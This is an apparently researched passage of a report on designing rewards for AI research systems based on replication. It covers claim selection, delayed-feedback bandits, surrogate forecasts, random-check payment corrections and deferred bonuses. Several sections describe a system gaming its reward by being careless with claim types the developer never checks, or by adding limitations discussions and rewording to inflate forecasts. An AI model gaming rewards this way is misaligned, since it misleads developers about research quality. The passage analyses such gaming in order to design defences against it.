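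The advantage depends on good estimates. A developer that can judge importance but not doubt can do no better than the importance rule, which still beats the lottery, while one that can judge only doubt does worse than the lottery. In this example, then, knowing the harm is more useful than accurately predicting which claims will replicate. NIH has put money into choosing targets. One track of its replication prize, whose winners NIH (2026) announced in May, rewarded people for identifying important research that needed replication.

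SAI's median estimate for the cost of rerunning all of an ICML paper's experiments is $8,900. At that price, 200 checks would cost $1.78 million, about as much as the doubt rule saves. At the cancer project's $53,000 per check, none of the 1,000 claims would be worth checking.

### What selection does to credit

If the developer gives no credit for unchecked claims, whoever selects the claims to check also decides who can earn credit, and the best checks for finding errors are not the best ones for rewarding good work. Under the expected-value rule, 54 true claims and 7 false ones would earn credit. The other 246 true claims would earn nothing, 240 of them because nobody checked them. Those 240 include all 160 true major claims, which the developer passed over because they were probably right. Choosing by importance would reward 144 true claims but prevent less than half as much harm.

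Rewarding human scientists when their claims replicate would give great power over careers to whoever chooses which claims to test. In NIH's proposal, a committee of outside experts would review replication projects for feasibility and potential impact. That is a sensible way to spend a research budget, but if promotions depended on the results, scientists whose work was hard to repeat would lose out, however good it was.

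Rewarding unchecked claims by default avoids this problem but weakens the rule. Under the expected-value rule, the developer would reward 861 claims, and 567 of them (66 percent) would be false, compared with 70 percent if it checked nothing. An AI research system could also learn which types of claim the developer never checks and be careless with those.

A lottery makes this harder, because any claim might be checked. If the developer assigned 50 of its 200 checks by lottery among the claims it had not already chosen, each of those claims would have a 6 percent chance of being checked, but the harm prevented would fall from $8.0 million to about $6.5 million.

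The developer of an AI system could reward only checked claims without favoring any type of claim. It could check a random fifth of the claims and give five times the normal reward for each one that passes. A true claim would then earn an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 5, or 0.9 of the normal reward, and a false claim would earn 0.05, the same averages as if the developer had checked everything. The rewards would vary more from claim to claim, so the system would need more of them to learn as much. This method would suit human researchers less well, because it is hard to plan a career when each claim has only a one-in-five chance of being considered.

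### Checking a claim when someone first builds on it

The developer could also wait to check a claim until someone wants to use it. Isager and colleagues point out that replication can improve only future decisions, so the best time to check a claim is just before the first expensive decision that depends on it. If people only ever build on 100 of the 1,000 claims, the developer could check all 100 for half of its budget, without having to predict which claims will matter.

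Medicine has obvious points at which to replicate claims. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory research on cancer to a diagnostic machine that determines which ideas should go on to clinical trials. Bekkers wants successful replication before a claim guides medical practice, and NIH says its proposed centers could be used to confirm prominent results before they reach the clinic. A $53,000 replication would add less than 0.2 percent to the cost of a $30 million trial.

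Late checks have drawbacks for authors. A true claim in an unfashionable field might never earn credit because nobody builds on it. Evidence also gets harder to find over time. The cancer project began only one to three years after its papers appeared, and it still obtained no original data for 68 percent of the experiments. So authors would need to deposit their data and materials when they submit a claim, even though the check might never happen.

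Someone also has to notice that people are relying on a claim. A large trial is easy to spot, but a hundred laboratories might each spend a few thousand dollars on the same false idea, and none would have enough at stake to pay for a replication. If the first user has to pay, scientists may avoid admitting what their work depends on, a temptation that a shared fund would remove.

The developer of an AI research system could do this more easily, because it can record which earlier claims the system uses when planning experiments. The developer could then order a check before a plan that depends on an unchecked claim uses more than a set amount of computing time.

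## Learning from rewards that arrive late

A developer who waits for replication may not learn whether a claim holds up until months after the research system chose to work on it. Meanwhile, the system has to keep choosing what to study. Researchers have worked out how much such delays worsen a learning algorithm's performance, at least when each choice is simple.

### Ten directions and 1,200 unpaid claims

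Much of this research concerns the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and sees the reward only for the option it chose. It must try each option often enough to judge it, but each time it tries a poor option, it misses a chance to use a better one.

Suppose an AI research system chooses among ten research directions, such as new training methods or ways to find mislabeled data. It picks one direction for each claim and receives a reward of 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Its regret is how much more reward it would have received by always choosing the best single direction. If the best direction would have produced 4,000 replicated claims and the system produced 3,500, its regret is 500.

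The system submits 100 claims a week, and each replication takes 12 weeks.

1. In week 1 the system knows nothing, so it spreads its claims over the ten directions.
2. By the end of week 12 it has submitted 1,200 claims without seeing a single verdict.
3. In week 13 the verdicts on the first 100 claims arrive. The system updates its estimates, but it also submits 100 new claims, so 1,200 remain unpaid.
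4. From then on it gets 100 verdicts a week, as many as it would without a delay, but each concerns a choice it made 12 weeks earlier.

How much this matters depends mainly on whether the directions keep their value.

### When each direction has fixed odds

In the easier version of the problem, each direction has a fixed chance of producing a claim that replicates, and the length of the delay doesn't depend on the result. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay then adds to regret rather than multiplying it. The paper's method stores incoming results in a separate queue for each direction and passes one to an ordinary bandit algorithm each time the algorithm picks that direction. Results from the same direction are interchangeable, so the algorithm learns as if there were no delay. The extra regret comes from claims the system submits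 while the queue for the chosen direction is empty.

Suppose the best direction succeeds 40 percent of the time and the other nine 30 percent. If the system spreads its first 1,200 claims evenly before any verdicts arrive, 1,080 go to the poorer directions, which on average yields about 108 fewer successes than putting every claim in the best one. Even if every verdict were immediate, the system would lose more successes than that while learning which direction is best, because a 10-point difference takes many claims to detect.

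Some algorithms handle delay much better than others. UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a popular algorithm, always picks the option with the highest plausible value. If no new results arrive for 12 weeks, UCB may put all 1,200 claims into one direction, then do the same with the next direction. Successive elimination instead tries all remaining options equally and drops one only when it is clearly worse. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) proves that a fixed delay can increase UCB's regret in proportion to the delay times the number of options. For successive elimination, the added regret is at most of the order of the delay itself. In the paper's simulations with 20 options, UCB did better when delays were short, but successive elimination overtook it at a delay of about 200 rounds.

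### When the odds can change

A research direction's odds of success change over time. The easy discoveries run out, and new AI models can make findings about older ones obsolete. Theorists cover such changes with the adversarial version of the problem, in which rewards can follow any pattern, including the worst one for the algorithm. Guarantees for this version hold however the odds change, whether or not there is a real opponent.

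Joulani and colleagues handled delay in this version by running many copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation. With 1,200 claims outstanding, they would need 1,201 copies so that each copy's last verdict arrives before its next turn. But if the system submits 10,000 claims, each copy learns from only eight or nine of them. The bound on regret grows by a factor of about 35 (√1,201). Joulani and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that this increase is unavoidable for bandit algorithms.

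Later work showed that they need not. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, used a single learner that updates whenever a result arrives. They showed that its choices can't drift very far during the wait, so acting on old information costs less than the earlier bound suggested. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, then achieved regret of the order of

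√(KT) + √(D log K)

where K is the number of options, T is the number of rounds and D is the total delay, found by adding up the delays of all the rounds. The logarithm is the natural one. Their algorithm doesn't need to know the delays in advance, and for equal delays no algorithm can improve on this order.

With 10 directions, 10,000 claims and a delay of 1,200 claims each, D is about 12 million. The table drops all constants.

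| Case | Order of the bound | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing odds, no delay | √(KT) | 316 |
| Changing odds, copies in rotation | √(1,201 × KT) | 10,960 |
| Changing odds, Zimmert and Seldin | √(KT) + √(D log K) | 316 + 5,260 |
| Fixed odds, regret added by the delay | the delay | 1,200 |

These figures are useful for comparing the cases but do not predict actual losses. With its constants restored, Zimmert and Seldin's bound is about 16,100 lost successes for a system that submits 10,000 claims, which can't lose more than 10,000. The bound first falls below the number of claims at about 26,000 claims, or five years of work. For a shorter project with a 12-week delay, it therefore guarantees nothing if the directions can change arbitrarily.

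Most research probably falls between the two versions. A direction's prospects may be fairly stable for a few months, until a new model or method changes them. A developer could use the fixed-odds approach and give old verdicts less weight, but would have to guess how quickly the field changes.

### Claims that never get a verdict

We have assumed so far that every claim eventually receives a verdict. In practice, a developer may check only some claims, and some checks will never finish. Statisticians call such missing results censored.

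If verdicts are missing purely by chance, the learner just has less to learn from. Lancewicki and colleagues showed that when each result arrives with a fixed probability *p*, the ordinary part of the regret grows by a factor of about 1/*p*. Checking a random fifth of the claims could therefore make that part about five times as large.

With changing odds and long delays, checking fewer claims can cost surprisingly little. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, studied learners that can track only C unfinished results at once. For a fixed delay *d*, the best achievable regret is of the order of

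√(TK(1 + d/C) + Td log K)

In the example, if the developer tracked only 40 of the 1,200 claims awaiting rewards, it would avoid 97 percent of the checks, and the bound would rise by 5 percent, from about 5,280 to about 5,540. The increase is small partly because the delay has already made the bound so large. The result applies to choosing directions, not to giving each claim the reward it deserves.

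*Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026) warns that favoring quick feedback can discard useful information, because longer or harder tasks can have systematically different outcomes. A developer with few replicators might run this risk by tracking the claims that are quickest to check.

Waiting indefinitely for a few very late results is also a mistake. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 claims stay unresolved until the end and the rest get immediate verdicts. Those 200 add about 2 million to the total delay, which makes the delay term about 2,150. Ignoring those 200 results adds at most 200, since each claim can account for at most one lost success. Zimmert and Seldin's refined algorithm determines when to stop counting a late result, without needing advance information about which results will be late.

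### When failures take longer to report

Failed replications can also take longer to report than successful ones. A replicator who confirms a claim can report it at once, while one who gets a different result may first repeat the experiment, look for bugs and write to the author.

Suppose the system submits 100 claims in each of two directions, and assume every verdict is correct. In direction A, 60 claims are true and all the verdicts arrive within 4 weeks. In direction B, 40 are true, and the successes arrive within 4 weeks but the failures take 20. After 10 weeks the system has received 60 successes and 40 failures from A, and 40 successes and no failures from B. If it averages the verdicts it has, A scores 60 percent and B scores 100 percent, so it will move its work to B, the worse direction.

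Lancewicki and colleagues address this by calculating each direction's score twice, once as if all its pending claims will succeed and once as if they will all fail. After 10 weeks, A's score is exactly 60 percent, while B's could be from 40 to 100 percent. The algorithm keeps both directions until the ranges no longer overlap, with some extra allowance for chance.

In one simulation, the best option's successes and the other options' failures arrived 5,000 rounds late. UCB favored the worse options at first and never made up the loss. Ordinary successive elimination discarded the best option permanently.

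A learner choosing among directions with fixed odds of success can do well once half of the verdicts have arrived, provided that delays don't depend on results. If they do, Lancewicki and colleagues' guarantee depends on how long nearly all of the verdicts take to arrive. For a 10-point difference in success rates between directions, that means 97.5 percent of them.

If too many verdicts never arrive, no algorithm can learn which direction is better. Han (2026) proves this in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, using a case like this one. In each of two directions, replicators confirm 45 percent of claims, refute 45 percent and never report on the other 10 percent. The unreported claims are all true in one direction and all false in the other, so the real success rates are 55 and 45 percent. The verdicts would look the same if the two directions were swapped,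 so no system could do better on average than guessing, which loses about 500 successes over 10,000 claims compared with always choosing the better direction.

Han also shows that if the algorithm treats every pending claim as a success, missing reports of failure do more harm than missing reports of success. A missing success causes no error because the algorithm has already assumed it. Performance depends on how quickly replicators report failures in the poorer directions. A developer who uses such an algorithm should therefore ask replicators to report a failure promptly, even if they want to investigate further.

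A simpler solution is to release all the verdicts on a week's claims together, on a fixed date. This delays the quick successes but stops them from arriving before the other verdicts. It works only if replicators reach a verdict on nearly every claim by that date.

### Shared verdicts and early signs

A verdict is less useful if the learner can't tell which choice it belongs to. When odds can change, algorithms usually weight each result according to how likely they were to choose that option at the time. In *Bandit Online Learning with Unknown Delays*, Li, Chen and Giannakis (2019) point out that if a result arrives without its date, the learner can't look up this probability. Their method uses the current probability instead and limits the error this introduces.

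The missing dates can weaken the guarantee on an algorithm's performance. *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays* (Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares bounds for the same basic algorithm with and without dates, and in the example the bound without them is about three times as large. A developer can avoid this problem by giving every claim an identifier that stays with its verdict. A single verdict on a whole paper causes a similar problem if the paper's claims come from different directions.

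The opposite situation, where one claim receives several verdicts, is easier to handle. If three replicators finish months apart, the system can learn from each result as it arrives. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for this kind of feedback, although its example is users rating advertisements.

The system may also see early signs of how a replication will turn out. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, mention preliminary reviews of a paper as an early sign of whether a journal will accept it. They studied learners that immediately see one of S possible signals and get the result later. If the relation between signal and result is stable and S is smaller than the delay d, the regret is of the order of √((K + S)T), compared with √((K + d)T) without signals.

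Suppose a reviewer grades each new claim weak, fair or strong. The bound in the example then falls from about 3,480 to 360, ignoring logarithms. But this assumes that two claims with the same grade are equally likely to replicate, whichever direction they came from. If the relation between grades and replication can change arbitrarily, Esposito and colleagues show that such signals don't improve the worst case. Rewarding a system for good grades may cause such a change, whether the grades come from a reviewer or from a model trained to predict replication.

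### One verdict for thousands of steps

A bandit algorithm treats each claim as one choice, but a research system may take thousands of steps to produce a claim, including reading papers, writing code and deciding which results to report. Reinforcement learning trains the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose each step.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use discounting, which makes a reward count for less the further away it is. If the discount factor is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its value (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). The choice of research question, which comes early and may matter most, would then get almost no credit. With a factor of 0.999, the same reward would count for 37 percent of its value.

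The 12-week wait doesn't have to reduce the reward further, because the system takes no steps on the claim during that time. The developer can store a record of the work and attach the verdict when it arrives. Discounting the reward by calendar time would teach the system to prefer claims that can be checked quickly.

The training method still has to divide the credit among the steps. The simplest way is to give every step the same credit. This can work, because useful steps appear more often in successful projects, but it takes many projects. If a system takes 2,000 steps and ruins its claim in one of them by choosing settings on the test data, the other 1,999 steps get the same blame.

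*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential earlier method. It trains a neural network to predict the final reward from the steps so far, then credits each step with the change in the prediction. For example, if the predicted chance of replication rises from 30 to 60 percent when the system adds a proper control experiment, that step earns 0.3. If it then falls to 20 percent when the system tunes on the test data, that step earns −0.4.

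RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards and helped in some Atari games. But a program can play a game thousands of times and get a final score each time. A research system that gets 100 verdicts a week has far less data for training such a network, and the network might credit steps that tend to accompany success without causing it.

Newer methods for language model agents compare several attempts at the same task. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) look for points where attempts reached the same situation but took different actions. If attempts that opened one cabinet usually succeeded and attempts that opened another usually failed, opening the first cabinet gets more credit. The method beat a version that gave every step in an attempt equal credit by more than 12 percent on simulated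 household tasks and more than 9 percent on simulated online shopping. But these tasks are short, and two research projects will rarely reach exactly the same situation.

A judge that weights each step, like the one Falck and colleagues used to train their replication agent Faraday, can divide credit among a project's steps even if no other project passes through the same situations. But it can credit the wrong step. Faraday also received its scores soon after each short attempt, whereas a verdict that arrives months later is harder to train on because the system has changed by then.

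### Verdicts on an older version of the system

If the developer keeps training the system during the wait, each verdict applies to work done by an older policy. The usual correction weights each step by the current policy's probability of taking it, divided by the old policy's probability. If the old policy took a step with probability 20 percent and the current one would take it with probability 5 percent, the step gets a weight of 0.25.

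Over a long project, these corrections multiply. If the current policy is 1 percent more likely to take each of 1,000 steps, the combined weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If it is 1 percent less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few projects could then dominate the training. Developers usually cap the weights or correct each step separately, which makes training more stable but leaves some error.

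*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a mild form of this problem. It trains language models on answers from slightly older versions of themselves, limits how many versions old an answer may be, and adjusts the training rule to account for the difference. A developer might update a research system hundreds of times in 12 weeks, far more than such a limit would normally allow.

The developer could avoid the mismatch by freezing the policy until the verdicts arrive, but would then update it only about four times a year. If the developer keeps training instead, it should save each version of the policy and the probability of every step, since it can't calculate the corrections without them.

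### Which delays do harm

A steady 12-week delay is fairly harmless for choosing among directions whose odds stay the same, but a growing delay is much worse. Suppose replicators can check only 50 of the 100 claims submitted each week and take them in order. A claim from week 10 waits about 10 weeks for its check to start, and a claim from week 100 waits about 100. The total delay then grows with the square of the number of claims. Ryabchenko and colleagues note that if the odds can also change, regret in proportion to the number of claims becomes unavoidable.

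The developer can prevent this by checking only a random half of each week's claims. The replicators would do the same amount of work and produce as many verdicts, but each verdict would always arrive about 12 weeks after its claim. Choosing the claims at random also keeps their results from influencing which ones go unchecked.

Even a constant delay harms the training of individual steps, because the policy keeps changing while the developer waits for replication results. Late results are probably more useful for deciding which research directions deserve more work and for testing whether the early signals used to train those steps still predict replication.

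## Predicted replicability as an interim reward

A developer could reward its research system immediately by using a forecast of replication as a surrogate reward, rather than waiting 12 weeks for the verdict. If a new claim seems to have a 70 percent chance of replicating, the system gets 0.7 of the reward for a replicated claim. Researchers have tested such forecasts mainly on social science, where groups of experts predict replication fairly well and computer models less reliably. But a system rewarded this way gains by raising the forecast, which can be much easier than making the claim true.

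### Surveys and prediction markets

In a forecasting survey, each researcher states how likely a result is to replicate, and the organizers average the answers. In a prediction market, researchers trade contracts that pay $1 if the result replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 percent expects to profit by buying at 55 cents, and these purchases push the price up. The final price is therefore a rough estimate of the probability that the result will replicate.

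In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran markets on whether 44 studies from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology would replicate. They gave each participant $100 to trade with, and 47 people traded in the first round and 45 in the second. Replicators finished 41 of the studies. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the markets predicted 29 of the 41 results correctly, or 71 percent. The average survey answer was correct for only 23 of 40. However, 25 of the 41 replications failed, so always predicting failure would have been correct 61 percent of the time.

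Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled this project with three others, covering 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated. Markets correctly predicted 73 percent of the outcomes, and surveys 66 percent. The forecasters were too optimistic, with an average final market price of 63 cents. A developer who used these prices as rewards would have rewarded about 65 successful replications when about 50 occurred. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found the same optimism about classic psychology studies. The markets predicted that 70 percent would replicate, and 57 percent did.

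The SCORE program collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers using two methods. Replication Markets used surveys and markets, while repliCATS had groups discuss each claim before combining their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 replications. Median accuracy was 73 percent for Replication Markets and 68 percent for repliCATS, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few replications. The Center for Open Science reports 76 and 78 percent, but these higher figures come from the best-performing metric for each method.

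### Models trained on past replications

A computer model can score thousands of claims faster than people can. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained one on 131 replications, using features such as sample size, effect size, P-value and the length of the paper. It was right about 70 percent of the time on studies held out of its training. They also registered its forecasts for 21 new replications, and 71 percent of those were right. The prediction market for the same 21 studies was right on 86 percent.

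Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, instead predicted replicability from the wording of papers. They trained their model on 96 psychology papers, and its accuracy on other studies ranged from 65 to 78 percent. Yang (2019), in *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, reports 317 test studies. The researchers could not tell which patterns in the text the model relied on.

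A later version, trained on 388 papers, scored more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found that the model's training data had 37 duplicate entries and that its scores were related to features of style, such as the number of nouns. Their own version, trained without the duplicates, was still right 70 percent of the time, so writing style may well carry some information about replicability.

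More recent tests have been less encouraging. *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) reports that none of SCORE's three automated systems could distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition in which teams could use any automated method, including language models. Forecasts were judged by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a successful replication counts as 1 and a failed one as 0. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

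| Round | Teams | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 32 points |

The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, and the third used claims from a project on health behavior. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected too many successes in the third round, because 55 percent of claims had replicated in the second and 46 percent did in the third. The center had called for scores consistently below 0.20 before treating automated forecasts as a workable way to evaluate research.

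These results don't show how well language models do compared with other methods. Language models are difficult to test on older studies because they may have read about the replications during training. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) had language models reanalyze the data from 180 studies, but this tests reproduction rather than replication.

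### Combining people and models

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people and artificial traders bet in the same markets. They based the artificial traders on 402 past replication outcomes. Each trader represents one past study and buys contracts on new claims that resemble it, betting that they will have the same outcome. In 2023, 97 researchers took part in 12-hour markets on 30 claims, five from each of six fields, before the replication results were public.

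The hybrid markets missed the outcome by an average of 0.45, slightly better than 0.47 for the artificial traders alone. However, the artificial traders predicted success for all 30 claims and were correct on 17, while the hybrid markets were correct on 16. Both had Brier scores of about 0.25 when calculated from final prices, so neither did noticeably better than forecasting 0.5 every time. Fifteen of the claims also had markets with only human traders. Judged by final prices, those markets were correct on 9 of the 15 claims and the hybrid markets on 7. These samples are too small to rank the methods, but they give little reason to expect that adding this kind of artificial trader would help much.

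### Why a good forecast can be a bad reward

A forecasting model learns which features tend to accompany replicable work, whether or not they make the work replicable. Altmejd and colleagues, for example, found that longer papers replicated less often. They point out that if scientists shortened their papers without improving their research, length would gradually stop predicting replication. Claims about interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, also replicated less often, in 8 of 41 cases compared with 48 of 90 for other claims. But if a low forecast led scientists to test interactions with larger samples, their claims would probably become more reliable.

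Wording is especially easy to change. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* argues that authors could adjust their text to suit a model, so a model used for important decisions would not stay accurate for long. In Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), Uzzi hoped that scientists would run their own drafts through the model and look for mistakes if the score was low. But a scientist paid on the score could instead reword the draft until the score rose, and an AI research system could try hundreds of versions. Markets can also be manipulated, since an author whose promotion depends on a price has a reason to buy contracts on their own claim.

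Suppose 300 of a system's 1,000 claims would replicate. The papers for 300 of the 1,000 claims discuss the study's limitations in detail, and 210 of those claims would replicate, because careful work and careful writing often go together. Only 90 of the other 700 would. A well-trained model therefore forecasts a 0.7 probability of replication for claims with a discussion of limitations and about 0.13 for the rest. If each claim's reward equals its forecast, the rewards total 300, the same as the number of claims that would replicate.

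The system then learns to add a discussion of limitations to every paper. Its research is no better, and 300 claims would still replicate, but every claim now gets a forecast of 0.7, so the system earns 700 rewards.

### The condition for a valid surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for using an early measure in a medical trial in place of a later outcome. Once we know the early measure, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

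P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the later outcome, S is the surrogate and T is the treatment. A drug that shrinks tumors without helping patients live longer violates this condition, and one danger of accelerated approval is that such a drug may be approved.

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang later showed how to combine several early measures into one forecast, called a surrogate index. In a study of a California job training program, they found that employment over the first year and a half could have predicted the program's effect on employment over nine years. Their method also requires that the early measures relate to the outcome in the same way in the new setting as in the data used to build the forecast.

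A replication forecast is a kind of surrogate index, and rewarding authors based on it is a treatment. In the example, claims with a forecast of 0.7 replicate 70 percent of the time when nobody is rewarded based on the forecast, but only 30 percent of the time once the system has adapted to the reward. The forecast alone is then no longer enough to predict replication, because the chance of replication at a given forecast also depends on whether the author was rewarded based on it. For the same reason, early signs help a bandit algorithm only while their relation to the outcome stays stable.

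The accuracy of surveys, markets and models was measured on papers whose authors had not been rewarded based on the forecasts, so it is weak evidence of how accurate those forecasts would be if they were used as rewards.

### Correcting the payments with random checks

Dreber and colleagues suggested running markets on many studies and then replicating a random subset, so that traders have real outcomes to bet on. A developer can use the same kind of random check to correct its payments. Let *f* be the forecast, π the share of claims the developer checks, and *y* the result of a check, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The developer pays

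- *f* for a claim it doesn't check
- *f* + (*y* − *f*)/π for a claim it checks

Suppose the system has learned to get a forecast of 0.7 for all 1,000 claims, and the developer then checks a fifth of them.

| Outcome | Claims | Payment per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not checked | 800 | 0.7 | 560 |
| Checked and replicated | 60 | 2.2 | 132 |
| Checked and failed | 140 | −2.8 | −392 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 0.3 on average | 300 |

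The average reward is 0.3, the true replication rate, even though the forecast is far too high. Dividing by π makes the correction on each checked claim large enough to also offset the error on the four similar claims that nobody checked. A claim that would fail receives 0.7 with probability 4/5 and −2.8 with probability 1/5, which averages to zero. Raising its forecast would not change that average.

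This works for any forecast if the developer finalizes it before choosing which claims to check, and chooses those claims at random. It doesn't correct mistakes in the checks.

### Negative payments

If the developer gives any reward based on forecasts and doesn't check every claim, some rewards have to be negative. The penalty for a failed check is *f*(1 − π)/π, which offsets the rewards that similar unchecked claims have received. Checking half of the claims would reduce the penalty in the example from 2.8 to 0.7.

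An AI system's training reward can be negative, but some training methods limit extreme rewards. If the developer limited rewards to between −1 and 1, a false claim with a forecast of 0.7 would earn an average of 0.36 instead of zero, so the system would again gain from raising forecasts.

Few human researchers would risk losing nearly three times the reward for a successful claim over one failed check. If the developer paid nothing for failed checks instead of imposing a penalty, a false claim with a forecast of 0.7 would earn 0.56 on average. Adding a flat payment of 2.8 to every claim would keep all payments positive, but people could then earn money by submitting worthless claims.

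### Noise in the payments

Payments that range from −2.8 to 2.2 also make it harder to learn which research is working. If a share *q* of claims would replicate, the variance of the payments is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − π)/π × Brier score

The first part would remain even if the developer checked every claim. The second part comes from checking only some claims, and it grows as the forecasts get worse. The table applies this formula to the example, with a fifth of claims checked. The last column shows how many checks the developer needs to measure the replication rate as precisely as if it had 100 claims and checked them all.

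| Forecast | Brier score | Variance | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 0.13, before the system adapts | 0.14 | 0.78 | 74 |
| 0.3 for every claim | 0.21 | 1.05 | 100 |
| 0 for every claim | 0.30 | 1.41 | 134 |
| 0.7 for every claim, after the system adapts | 0.37 | 1.69 | 161 |

Forecasting 0 for every claim amounts to the lottery described earlier, in which the developer gives five times the normal reward for each checked claim that passes. A forecast reduces the number of checks needed only if it is more accurate than assigning every claim the overall replication rate, and automated forecasts have not yet been much more accurate than that. If half of all claims would replicate, even a Brier score of 0.20 would reduce the number of checks only from 100 to 84. The main benefit of basing rewards on forecasts would then be that the rewards arrive sooner.

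### Retraining the forecaster

The random checks also show when the forecasts have stopped working. If the system submits 100 claims a week and the developer checks 20 of them, forecasts of 0.7 imply about 14 successes, and finding only 6 would be very unlikely by chance. But that result arrives 12 weeks late, after the system has submitted another 1,200 claims and received inflated rewards for them. The corrections will eventually offset the excess on average, but in the meantime training rewards the system for writing about limitations.

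The developer can then retrain the forecaster on the checked claims, and it will learn that a discussion of limitations no longer predicts replication. At 20 checks a week, the developer would collect about 1,040 outcomes a year, more than twice as many as Chakravorti and colleagues had. The developer should train the forecaster on claims chosen at random for checking. If it mostly checked claims with low forecasts, it would see few of the false claims that receive high ones.

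After each retraining, the system can search for another feature that raises its score. Keeping the forecaster secret won't prevent this, because every reward reveals a score. The developer can slow the process by moving all forecasts closer to the overall replication rate, which leaves less to gain from a high score. It can also base forecasts on things that are hard to change without doing better research, such as the number of seeds the system ran, taken from the developer's logs.

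## Deferred bonuses, clawback and research escrow

A developer can also give part of the real reward when the system submits a claim and hold the rest until the replicator reports. Banks have paid many senior staff this way since the financial crisis of 2007–08, so there is some evidence on how people respond.

### Why banks hold back part of a bonus

Suppose a loan officer makes a large, risky loan. The bank earns fees and interest from the first year, but the borrower may not default until the fourth. If the bank pays a full bonus on the first year's profit, the officer gains from the loan even if the borrower later defaults.

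Banks have three ways to deal with this. Deferral means awarding a bonus now but paying part of it years later. Malus means reducing or canceling the deferred part before paying it, for instance because the loan has gone bad. Clawback means demanding money back after paying it. Malus is easier to enforce than clawback because the bank still has the money.

### The current rules

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, adopted principles meant to reduce excessive risk-taking (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*). Its standards call for banks to defer 40 to 60 percent of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years. EU law requires banks to defer at least 40 percent of bonuses, or 60 percent of very large ones, generally for four to five years. It also subjects the deferred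 part to malus, which means the bank can reduce or cancel it before paying it out.

The UK used to make some senior managers wait seven years for their full bonuses. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral to four years for everyone the deferral rules cover. Banks must now defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 percent of the rest, which is £468,000 on a bonus of £1 million.

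The regulator chose four years partly because its analysis showed that 70 percent of bad outcomes came to light within four years of a decision, but less than half within three. Banks can pay the deferred part in yearly installments. If there are four equal installments and a loss surfaces after three and a half years, the bank can cancel only the last £117,000 and has to claw back anything more. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Bankers bonuses the final rules*, the period for recovering bonuses is still five years, or seven for senior managers.

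The main US rule relies on clawback alone and covers executives of all kinds of listed companies. Under Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, a company that has to correct its accounts must recover any performance pay from the previous three years that executives would not have earned on the corrected figures, even if they did nothing wrong. Replication-gated credit is similar, since an honest author whose claim fails to replicate also loses the reward.

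### How long to wait

Hoffmann and colleagues' *Only Time Will Tell* (2021) sets out a theory of when to pay someone whose work is hard to judge at first. Researchers are one of its examples, because patents and citations take years to appear.

In the model, a worker chooses once between careful and careless work, and the employer can't see which. Evidence then arrives over time. Waiting never leaves the employer knowing less, but the worker is more impatient than the employer, so late pay has to be larger. The strength of the evidence at time *t* is

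I(*t*) = 1 − (probability of the best possible record after careless work) / (probability of that record after careful work)

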